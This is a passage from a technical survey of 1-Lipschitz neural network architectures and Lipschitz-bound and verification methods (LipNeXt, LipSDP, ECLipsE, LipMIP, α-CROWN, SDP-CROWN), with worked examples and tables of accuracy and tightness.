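where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and a version of the Cayley transform supplies A and B. Define d and s as before, and let u = BᵀΨs. The constraint on A and B makes the squared change in the output equal to 2‖Ψs‖² − 2‖u‖². The ReLU inequality gives ‖Ψs‖² ≤ √2 uᵀd. Together they bound the squared change by ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2u‖², so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Multiplying the norms of its two matrices could give 2 even when Ψ is the identity.

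Small departures from these formulas can break the guarantee. The original SLL code added 0.000001 to each q_i in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which meant the layer was no longer 1-Lipschitz. After Kai Hu reported the problem, Araujo and colleagues corrected it, and the certified accuracy of their largest CIFAR-10 network at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21%. Training had presumably pushed some q_i so close to zero that the added constant mattered.

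### LipNeXt

LipNeXt leaves the formulas Φ out and changes the optimiser. Hu and colleagues start from an orthogonal matrix X and compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss. They then keep only the part of it that points along the set of orthogonal matrices, a curved surface that mathematicians call the orthogonal manifold. This part corresponds to the skew-symmetric matrix S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), and the update with step size η is

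X ← X exp(−ηS).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. (The printed algorithm omits the step that makes the update skew-symmetric, although the equation behind it includes that step. Without it, the guarantee fails.)

Computing a full matrix exponential for every layer at every step would be slow, but the updates are small, so a few terms of its power series suffice. LipNeXt stops at A²/2 if the update matrix A has a Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.05. It adds one more term for norms up to 0.25 and another for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential for larger norms. SOC cannot use the same shortcut because it exponentiates the parameters themselves, which need not be small.

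The shortest series isn't quite orthogonal. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so each step can stretch some direction by up to a few parts in ten million. These errors accumulate over thousands of steps and push the constant above one, which makes the certificate invalid. To correct them, LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data) and resets X to UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Brau and colleagues point out that whether the constant really is one still depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, because LipNeXt trains in reduced precision.

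This optimiser works on matrices and not on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt does without convolutions. Each block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b),

where M and R are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels of each pixel, p is a learned signal that encodes position, σ is the activation, and S (no longer the matrix in the update) now stands for a spatial shift. The shift moves one sixteenth of the channels one pixel up, another sixteenth down, and two more to the left and right. It only rearranges values, so it preserves distances exactly, and information spreads further across the image with every block. The rotation R lets each block choose which combinations of channels to move. A BCOP piece works in a similar way.

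Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best, giving 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without any shift, accuracy fell to 62.2%, as expected of a network that barely compares neighbouring pixels. Accuracy was also lower, at 79.0%, when every channel was shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about position.

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged, so its Jacobian has only 1s and −1s on the diagonal. With β = ½ it is equivalent to MaxMin, since

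max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|) and min(a, b) = ½(a + b − |a − b|),

and a rotation by 45 degrees turns a pair (a, b) into its scaled difference and sum. LipNeXt uses β = ¾, which was better than MaxMin by less than one percentage point. The overall layout of LipNeXt comes from LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-regularised network. Transformer-era designs inspired the cheap mixing of neighbouring pixels, but LipNeXt does without attention, the mechanism at the core of transformers. Attention multiplies parts of the input by weights that also depend on the input, so its slope has no upper limit.

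### Why ReLU is a poor fit

The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz, with slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, but a plain ReLU network whose weight matrices all have norm at most one cannot represent it. No layer in such a network can lengthen the gradient, so the output can have slope ±1 only if no layer shortens it. Every first-layer neuron that responds to x must then be on for almost every x, because a neuron that is off removes its share of the gradient. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so the first layer's output is linear in x. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole network is linear and cannot equal |x|. The usual construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two layers of norm √2. Scaling both to norm one gives |x|/2, which has half the slope and half the certified radius.

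A network with MaxMin can compute |x| using weight matrices of norm one. The first layer sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|. A residual layer can also produce the absolute value, up to sign, using ReLU, since x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region.

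MaxMin is the smallest case of GroupSort, which divides the neurons into groups and sorts each group. Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced GroupSort in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019) and proved an approximation theorem for it by adapting the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function as closely as one likes if it meets two conditions. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Also, for any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member must take those values there. GroupSort networks meet these conditions because sorting computes maxima and minima.

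Brau and colleagues note that the theorem constrains the layers in the ℓ∞ norm and that extending it to ℓ2 is not straightforward. The difficulty appears when computing the maximum of two networks, because running them side by side on the same input keeps the ℓ∞ constant at 1 but can raise the ℓ2 constant to √2. All these results also concern a single score, while a classifier has one per class.

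Networks with ℓ2-constrained layers and MaxMin activations cannot represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. One example is a score that rises for two units, falls for one and rises for two again, always with slope 1 or −1. To turn at the peak without losing slope, the network has to fold the line there, as |x| does at zero, so points at equal distances on either side coincide and get the same score. But the score should be 2 below its peak value two units before the peak and back at that value two units after it. Folding at the trough fails in the same way. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks Are More Expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proved that MaxMin and all activations made of two linear pieces restrict what such networks can represent. It proposed the N-activation, which has slopes 1, −1 and 1 and learned turning points, so it can represent this score directly.

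### Rounded corners

All of these activations are piecewise linear. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, argues that this matters more than the simplicity of the Lipschitz certificate. He calls a certification method complete for a family of functions if, for every decision boundary the family can produce, at least one score function in the family has that boundary and allows the method to certify all truly robust points.

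By this definition, the Lipschitz certificate is complete for the family of all Lipschitz functions, because the certificate of the signed distance function from the previous section equals the distance to the boundary. The certificate is not complete for piecewise linear networks. The points whose certified radius is ε all have the same margin, so in these networks they lie on flat pieces that meet at corners. But the points at distance ε from a boundary with a corner form a rounded surface, which no piecewise linear score can match exactly, even if its Lipschitz constant is known exactly.

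Leino illustrates the possible size of the gap with a corner where d perpendicular faces meet. Just outside the corner is a cube of side ε. If the score's level surfaces run parallel to the faces, the certificate fails for every point in the cube, although only the points within ε of the corner are at risk. Those points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. The cube's farthest point is √d · ε from the boundary, so in high dimensions even very robust points can go uncertified.

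This is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how much of the test data lies near such corners. A piecewise linear network can also approximate a rounded surface with many small flat pieces. The theorem therefore shows that these networks need extra capacity to make certification tight, on top of what they need to find a good boundary. Leino suggests smooth activations to avoid this. LipNeXt already has one curved operation, a pooling step near the end that takes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over the image. Hu and colleagues chose it, however, to keep the network 1-Lipschitz.

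### What happens to clean accuracy

1-Lipschitz networks are less accurate on unaltered images. LipNeXt reaches 85.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with over 95% for networks trained without regard to robustness. The demand for large margins is a more likely cause than the Lipschitz constraint itself, since the signed distance function shows that the constraint alone doesn't force this loss. If a network has to reach a certain margin on most images and cannot round its score around corners, training may move or straighten the decision boundary, leaving some images on the wrong side. Leino also cites evidence that the classes in the standard datasets lie further apart than the usual radii require, so a perfect robust classifier could exist.

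Larger networks should help if capacity is part of the problem, and so far they do. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening LipNeXt fourfold raised its clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and also raised its certified accuracy. This only weakly supports Leino's explanation, since ordinary networks also improve with size. He warned that extra capacity could make robustness generalise worse, and Hu and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where still larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy. Adding synthetic training images fixed the problem. A LipNeXt of twice the size trained with these images reached 92.7% clean accuracy, so a good part of the gap seems to come from limited data and capacity.

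### Losses that enlarge the margin

The simplest training loss is the hinge loss max(0, √2ε − m), which penalises every example whose margin m is too small to certify radius ε. Prach and Lampert instead adapt Lipschitz-margin training, which modifies cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They subtract an offset u from the correct class's score, which has the same effect as adding u to every wrong class's score. They also divide all scores by a temperature t and multiply the loss by t. An offset of √2 corresponds to a target certified radius of 1.

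The temperature t controls how sharply the loss gradient falls as the margin grows. With a target margin u = √2, t = ¼ and a single rival class, the gradient with respect to the margin is 97% of its maximum at a margin of 0.5, 50% at √2 and 9% at 2.

Prach and Lampert trained the same small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five offsets and scaled the temperature along with them.

| Target radius (u/√2) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.424 | Certified at 1 |
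|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The network's Lipschitz bound is 1 in every row, so the differences come from training alone. With the smallest target, clean accuracy comes within four points of the 83.4% that Prach and Lampert measured for a standard convolutional network, but hardly any certificate reaches a radius of 0.424. At every radius, the largest target gives lower certified accuracy than a target of 4. LipNeXt shows the same trade-off between clean accuracy and certified radius on ImageNet, where its largest version has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.141 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

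Later losses are designed to allocate the available margin more carefully. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the best rival's score plus √2Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound, and trains with plain cross-entropy. An example then counts as correct only if the network can certify it. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adapts the offset to the rival classes that are close for each image. The logit annealing loss, introduced with BRO, reduces the reward for examples whose margin is already ample, so that training can concentrate on those still short of the target.

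## How can the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network be bounded more tightly?

The product bound doesn't account for misaligned layers or neurons that are off, but methods that use more computation can account for some of this after training. Semidefinite programming captures much of the misalignment between layers, and the fact that a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. Determining which neurons can be on together also requires the biases, and means either searching through on/off patterns or considering only a small region around one input.

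### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and two inputs that differ by d. Let v = W₁d be the change in the ReLUs' inputs and s the change in their outputs, so that the scores change by W₂s. Between any two points, a ReLU has an average slope between 0 and 1, which gives the inequality from the SLL proof,

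s_i(v_i − s_i) ≥ 0 for every neuron i.

LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier t_i ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

‖W₂s‖² + 2 Σ_i t_i s_i(v_i − s_i) ≤ ρ‖d‖²

for all vectors d and s, including those that the network cannot produce. For changes that it can produce, the sum is never negative, so ‖W₂s‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the condition becomes a matrix inequality,

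[ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ≼ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and ≼ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Its entries are linear in ρ and T, so a solver can find the global minimum. A deeper network needs a larger matrix but still has one multiplier per neuron.

Consider again the network with W₁ = diag(3, 1/3) and W₂ = diag(1/3, 3), whose product bound is 9. The two coordinates don't interact, so the matrix splits into a 2 × 2 block for each. With multipliers 1/9 and 9 and ρ = 1, the blocks are

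[ −1, 1/3 ; 1/3, −1/9 ] and [ −1, 3 ; 3, −9 ].

Each matrix has determinant zero and a negative diagonal, so neither has a positive eigenvalue. This proves a bound of 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. The factor of 81 between the multipliers offsets the opposite scalings in the two layers.

LipSDP can also improve on the product bound when the layers are already well scaled. In g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), both layers have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. When x changes by d, each ReLU's output changes by an amount between 0 and d, so their difference changes by at most |d|. LipSDP proves this bound of 1 with both multipliers equal to 1, and the bound is tight because g has slope 1 between 0 and 1. The product bound is larger because it must hold for any 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value, which can fall as well as rise and would give a slope of 2 between 0 and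 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) derives the product bound from the same framework by assuming only that the activations are 1-Lipschitz.

LipSDP is never looser than the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives a formula for multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality and reproduce the product bound, so the best multipliers give a bound at least as tight.

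### Where LipSDP remains loose

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound is again √2 × √2 = 2, and this time LipSDP also returns 2. When the input changes by d, the ReLUs' inputs change by d and −d. The vector s = (d, −d) satisfies both neurons' constraints with equality, so the multipliers drop out and the condition becomes 4d² ≤ ρd². Therefore √ρ is at least 2 for any choice of multipliers.

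That vector describes a network with both neurons on, but the first neuron is on only for positive x and the second only for negative x, so both are never on at once. Enumerating the on/off patterns that occur over some interval of x gives a slope of 1 in both cases.

LipSDP cannot rule out the other pattern because it does not use the biases. Adding any bias δ > 0, however small, gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(δ − x), which has slope 2 between 0 and δ. So 2 is the smallest bound that holds for these weights with every choice of biases. More generally, Kuang and colleagues argue that semidefinite methods in effect assume the worst biases, and that the resulting looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

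The same argument works for any on/off pattern, including those no input can produce, so LipSDP's bound is at least the steepest slope over all patterns. For the three-neuron network of Geuchen and colleagues, the bound is at least √8, twice the true constant.

On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP bounds close to ‖W_K … W₁‖₂, the slope with every neuron on. The true constant can be smaller than this norm, because the neurons of a ReLU network may never all be on at once, but they treated the norm as a lower bound and concluded that LipSDP was nearly exact. The experiment does show that methods using only the weights and the range of slopes could hardly have improved on LipSDP's bounds.

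They also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds a multiplier for each pair of neurons. It was meant to be the tightest version, but its bounds can be wrong. The extra constraint requires s_i − s_j to lie between 0 and v_i − v_j, which can fail when two neurons have different biases. In the example g, both ReLUs receive the same change, so the constraint would force their outputs to change equally. LipSDP-Network then certifies every positive bound, however small, for a function with slope 1. A diagonal T avoids the known counterexamples, as ul Abdeen and colleagues point out. LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per neuron and so a diagonal T, is therefore safe. In the comparisons below, "LipSDP" refers to this version.

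### Faster versions and what they give up

For a deep network, LipSDP's matrix has a row for every hidden neuron, and most later work tries to avoid processing the whole matrix at once. Some methods do this without loosening the bound. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most of the matrix is zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this sparsity to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. EP-LipSDP, one of the estimators covered in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), replaces the constraint with a penalty on the matrix's eigenvalues. It has the same optimum as LipSDP but uses less memory. Stopping it early may leave the matrix with a small positive eigenvalue, and ρ is then not a proved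 bound until it is corrected.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that the input changes by a vector of length at most one. The possible changes s in the outputs of layer i then all lie in an ellipsoid sᵀM_i s ≤ 1, where

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i and M₀ = I.

Here Λ_i is the diagonal matrix of layer i's multipliers. The Lipschitz bound is the largest change in the scores that the last ellipsoid allows.

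ECLipsE can give a looser bound than LipSDP because it chooses the multipliers in sequence. The decomposition itself is exact, since the right multipliers would give LipSDP's optimum. ECLipsE picks Λ_i to limit the change after the next weight matrix, W_{i+1}, without accounting for later layers. A network with one hidden layer has no later layers, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP. In a deeper network, an early choice can loosen the final bound. ECLipsE's bound can't be tighter than LipSDP's optimum, because its multipliers always satisfy LipSDP's condition. Xu and Sivaranjani report bounds close to, and sometimes better than, those of existing methods. Where they are better, the comparison must have been with a variant of LipSDP that needs less computation or a solver that stopped short of the optimum.

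ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programming altogether. It uses a single multiplier for each layer,

λ_i = 2 / ‖W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ‖₂,

which doesn't depend on the next weight matrix at all. No eigenvalue of M_i is then smaller than 1/‖W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ‖₂, and it follows that the bound never exceeds the product bound.

Syed and Hu derive several other formulas. ECLipsE-SN rescales the multiplier of ECLipsE-Fast by a tunable factor. ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, computed from the sum of absolute values in the neuron's row of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ. AOL rescales its columns similarly. On the diagonal example, the ECLipsE-GC formula gives exactly the multipliers 1/9 and 9.

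ECLipsE-GC can also give a looser bound than the product bound. One example is a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons whose weight vectors have length one and point 120 degrees apart, and any output weight vector of length one whose entries sum to zero. The product bound is 1.22, while ECLipsE-GC without further scaling gives 1.26. Syed and Hu note that one can't tell in advance which formula will be tightest on a given network, so it makes sense to compute several and keep the smallest bound.

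| Method | How it sets the multipliers | What it gives up compared with LipSDP | Bound on the diagonal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP, Chordal-LipSDP, EP-LipSDP | One per neuron, all optimised together | Nothing, if solved fully | 1 |
| ECLipsE | One per neuron, optimised layer by layer | The effect on later layers beyond the next | 1 |
| ECLipsE-GC | One per neuron, by formula | Optimisation; can be looser than the product bound | 1 |
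| LipSDP-Layer | One per layer, all optimised together | Differences between neurons in a layer | 4.56 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | One per layer, by formula | Differences between neurons, and the next layer's weights | 6.38 |
| Product bound | One per layer, from the norms | All information about alignment | 9 |

The diagonal example is an extreme case of bad scaling, so it exaggerates how much the bound loosens with one multiplier per layer. ECLipsE is the semidefinite method that Kuang and colleagues compared with rescaling. On their three-layer MNIST network, its bound was 1.5 times tighter than the product bound.

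The gain can be far larger in deep networks. Fazlyab and colleagues generated a random network with 100 hidden layers, split it into blocks of six, ran LipSDP on each block and multiplied the results. Splitting the network ignores misalignment between blocks but keeps each semidefinite program small. Kuang and colleagues cite the plot of this experiment as a case where the product bound is loose by a factor of more than 10²⁰, which is a factor of about 1.6 per layer over 100 layers.

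All of these methods except the product bound assume that each activation acts on one neuron and has a slope between 0 and 1. MaxMin breaks this assumption because it sorts neurons in pairs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to such activations. For a group of neurons, it allows the multiplier matrix λI + γ11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. This matrix works for sorting because sorting never increases the distance between two vectors and leaves the sum of each group unchanged.

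### Exact methods

To exclude impossible on/off patterns, a method must track the input that produces them. LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*) does this with a mixed-integer program that finds the largest gradient of a single score over a region with flat sides, such as an ℓ∞ ball.

Each ReLU gets a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. One set of constraints reproduces the network's calculation from the input forwards, biases included. It allows a = 1 only if the neuron's input is at least zero and a = 0 only if it is at most zero. A second set reproduces backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation that runs from the score back to the input. At each neuron, this calculation multiplies the gradient g arriving from the later layers by a. If g is known to lie between l and u, the equation y = ag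 is equivalent to the linear inequalities

la ≤ y ≤ ua and g − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ g − l(1 − a).

The solver then maximises the norm of the gradient over all inputs in the region. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, which can also be written with linear constraints and binary variables.

The proof that LipMIP is exact requires the network to be in "general position", which rules out coincidences between the inputs at which different neurons switch. The example f violates this because both of its neurons switch at x = 0. At that point the constraints allow both binary variables to be 1, so LipMIP would return 2, which is a valid upper bound but not the exact constant. Changing the second neuron to ReLU(−x − 0.01) separates the switching points, and LipMIP would then return 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost all weights and biases give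 networks in general position, so the problem should be rare after ordinary training.

The Euclidean length of a gradient is not piecewise linear, so computing the ℓ2 constant needs a different optimization program. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic terms as well as integer variables. It gives lower and upper bounds and states conditions under which both equal the exact constant.

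LipMIP's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In practice, solvers can often discard many patterns at once, and a run stopped early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting each a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxation, LipLP, is much easier to solve but gives a looser bound, since a neuron can now be partly on.

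A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Jordan and Dimakis prove that no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed even to approximate the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems. If the conjecture is true, every fast upper bound on these constants must be very loose on some networks, though not necessarily on trained ones.

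Branch-and-bound can also reach the exact constant. It starts with an upper bound for the whole region that is quick to compute, then picks a neuron that could be on or off and splits the region into those two cases. The larger of the two new bounds is valid for the whole region. For f on the interval from −1 to 1, the initial bound is 2. Splitting on the first neuron separates the positive inputs from the negative ones, which also determines whether the second neuron is on, so the bound in each half is 1. One split is enough here, but in general the number of cases can double with every neuron. Kuang and colleagues cite recent work by Biertümpfel and colleagues that combines an exponential-time search with semidefinite bounds to recover some of what LipSDP misses.

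### Local constants by bound propagation

A certificate for one image only needs a Lipschitz constant that holds near that image, where many neurons never switch between active and inactive. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* to bound the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant over a small ball around one input.

One method first passes linear bounds through the network to find a range for the input of every ReLU over a ball of network inputs. A ReLU whose range is entirely positive has slope 1 throughout the ball, while one whose range is entirely negative has slope 0 and drops out of the calculation. Only the slopes of ReLUs whose range contains zero remain undecided. If the ball is small enough that no range contains zero, the network is linear inside it, and the local Lipschitz constant is the norm of one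 matrix.

The method then passes bounds backwards to limit the gradient. At an undecided neuron, the gradient g from the later layers may pass through or be replaced by zero. If g lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the result is at most max(g, 0). The tightest straight line above this function on that range is

u(g − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this line gives an upper bound of 0.5 when g is zero. RecurJac, an earlier method, used a constant upper bound in such cases, which is 1 for every g. The linear bound also keeps the connection between g and the earlier layers, so errors are more likely to cancel. If time allows, branch-and-bound can split the undecided neurons to tighten the result further.

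In the ball from 4 to 6 around x = 5, the first neuron of the example f has an input between 4 and 6, so its slope is 1. The second neuron's input lies between −6 and −4, so its slope is 0. The score's slope is therefore 1, half of LipSDP's bound over all inputs.

A local Lipschitz constant is valid only within its ball, so a constant L_r for a ball of radius r can certify no more than the smaller of r and the radius that L_r gives. Suppose a binary classifier predicts one class where f is positive and the other where f is negative, so that the true radius at x = 5 is 5. LipSDP's bound certifies 5/2 = 2.5. A local bound on a ball of radius 4.9 has L_r = 1 and certifies the full 4.9. On a ball of radius 6, both neurons are undecided, and the local bound without branching is 2, which certifies only 2.5. A local method therefore has to find a suitable ball for each image, while a bound over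 all inputs is computed only once per network.

LipSDP can use the same information if it gives each neuron its own range of slopes, computed from the range of the neuron's input, as ul Abdeen and colleagues do. In the example, the slope ranges near x = 5 shrink to the single values 1 and 0, so LipSDP would also return 1.

### How much tighter the bounds are

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure how far other methods' bounds are from the exact constant. They tested two groups of small networks with three hidden layers. The first group had 60 hidden neurons and were trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and the constant was computed over ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1. The second group had 70 hidden neurons and ten inputs and were trained on synthetic data, and the constant was computed over the whole unit cube. FastLip, the predecessor of RecurJac, is a simpler form of bound propagation.

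| Bound | Digits, small balls: multiple of exact constant | Synthetic data, whole cube: multiple of exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 1 | 1 |
| LipLP | 1.39 | 4.62 |
| FastLip | 1.63 | 4.88 |
| LipSDP | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Product bound | 3.13 | 10.97 |

LipSDP and the local methods rank in opposite order in the two columns. In a small ball, most neurons probably stay on or stay off, so FastLip has few uncertain neurons to account for, while LipSDP's bound must still hold for every possible input. Over the whole cube, many more neurons can switch, and the local methods lose most of their advantage. FastLip is 1.9 times tighter than the product bound on the digits and 2.2 times tighter on the synthetic data, while LipSDP is 1.5 and 7.9 times tighter.

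Part of the excess in the last two rows comes from a change of norm. The experiment concerns ℓ∞ perturbations, but LipSDP and the product of spectral norms both bound the ℓ2 constant. Jordan and Dimakis converted the product bound by multiplying it by √d, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels and would be 55 for CIFAR-10. LipSDP needs the same conversion, which loosens the bound unless the steepest gradient is spread evenly over all the pixels. The conversion doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods, but it probably makes both look worse in the table than they would for ℓ2.

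Shi and colleagues report that their bounds are comparable to the exact ones on tiny networks and tighter than bounds from earlier relaxations on larger ones, including convolutional networks that previous local methods could not handle. Nobody knows the exact constant for those larger networks, so the upper bounds can be ranked, but it is unknown how loose the best one is.

Methods that need less computation may also look more accurate on small networks than they would on larger ones. Jordan and Dimakis tracked one network and found that the absolute errors of the estimates grew during training. In another experiment on synthetic data, they computed exact Lipschitz constants under different training schemes. Penalizing the squared size of the weights led to a larger constant than using no penalty, although one would expect the penalty to make a network smoother. Adversarial training, which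 uses attacked inputs and does not target the weights' norms, reduced the constant the most.

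## How much more do tighter verifiers certify on the same network?

Some verifiers prove directly, without using a Lipschitz constant, that F_y − F_j, the margin of the predicted class y over each other class j, stays positive throughout the ball. This can certify larger radii than even an exact Lipschitz constant, but on ℓ2 balls some of these verifiers are much looser than the product bound.

### Linear bounds

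α-CROWN, a widely used verifier, replaces each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose that a neuron's input z stays between l and u while the image varies over the ball. If this range contains zero, the neuron is unstable (it could be on or off), and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for every α between 0 and 1.

The method starts at the last hidden layer, where F_y − F_j is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. It replaces each ReLU with a positive weight by the lower line and each ReLU with a negative weight by the upper line, so the sum never increases. It then writes each z in terms of the previous layer's outputs and repeats the step until it reaches a linear function of the image, gᵀx + h, that never exceeds F_y − F_j in the ball. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around x̂, the minimum of this function is gᵀx̂ + h − ρ‖g‖₂. If this minimum is positive for every rival, the prediction is certified. The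 ranges l and u come from applying the same procedure to each neuron instead of F_y − F_j. Every choice of the α's gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can be used to improve the bound and can be stopped at any time.

For the score |x| + 1 from the earlier discussion of exact constants, α-CROWN can certify a ball of any size, while the Lipschitz certificate at x = 3 stopped at a radius of 4. The score equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1. If the ball contains zero, adding the lower lines for the two ReLUs gives a lower bound of (α₁ − α₂)x + 1. Setting α₁ = α₂ makes this bound 1, so the score stays positive throughout the ball.

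### Why an ℓ2 ball causes trouble

The upper lines are the weak point. Take a classifier with 100 inputs and the single score

s(x) = 20 − ReLU(x₁) − … − ReLU(x₁₀₀),

and consider the ball of radius 1 around the origin. The score is lowest when every input is 0.1, where it equals 10, so the prediction is robust.

Each input ranges from −1 to 1 over the ball, so the upper line is ReLU(x_i) ≤ x_i/2 + 1/2. Adding the 100 lines gives s(x) ≥ 20 − 50 − ½Σx_i. Within the ball Σx_i is at most 10, so α-CROWN's lower bound is −35, which is too low to certify the prediction. All the weights are negative, so there are no α's to tune.

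The bound is loose because the constant 50 is too large. It is the right constant for a box in which each input varies independently between −1 and 1, whose corners are at distance 10 from the centre. In n dimensions the corners are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. *SDP-CROWN* shows that for a layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, the constant can be too large by a factor of up to √n. In the example it is too large by exactly this factor, since a constant of 5 is enough and gives the true minimum of 20 − 5 − 5 = 10. For ℓ∞ perturbations the set of allowed images is itself a box, so the first layer doesn't have this problem.

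In this example, the product bound is exact, while α-CROWN's bound is off by 45. The output weights have length 10 and the ReLUs have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the score can fall by at most 10 within the ball.

### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes g that α-CROWN has chosen and recomputes the constant for a ball instead of a box. Suppose the vector z of inputs to a layer's ReLUs lies in a ball of radius r around ẑ, and let c be the vector of weights on the ReLU outputs. The best constant is then the minimum of cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz over the ball. This minimum is hard to compute directly because the ball constrains the inputs jointly, so if one is far from its value in ẑ, the others must be close to theirs.

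*SDP-CROWN* derives a lower bound on this value from a semidefinite relaxation, but there is also a more elementary proof. For any λ > 0, the term (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − r²) is never positive inside the ball, so adding it can only lower the expression. The result is a sum with one term per neuron, and minimising each term separately gives the constant

h = −½ [λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/λ) Σ_i φ_i²], where φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0).

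Every λ > 0 gives a valid constant, so gradient ascent can tune λ along with the α's. Traditional semidefinite verifiers need about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons, while this formula adds one. In the example, every φ_i is −½ and h = −½(λ + 25/λ). The best choice is λ = 5, which gives h = −5 and the exact bound of 10.

The paper proves that the best λ gives the exact constant when the ball is centred at zero. For other centres, there is no formula for the improvement. In the paper's three-layer example, the bound improves from −2 to −√2, but that comparison uses unusually crude ranges for the neurons. α-CROWN would also reach −√2 with the ranges it normally computes.

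For deeper layers, SDP-CROWN computes the ball's radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norms of all the layers so far, so it relies on a product bound internally. The centre is the vector that the network computes for the unaltered image. (The printed formula for the centre leaves out the ReLUs, which would make the ball invalid in general.) Larger norms give larger, less informative balls, and a large ball may contain the whole box and add no information.

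### Keeping the shape of the reachable set

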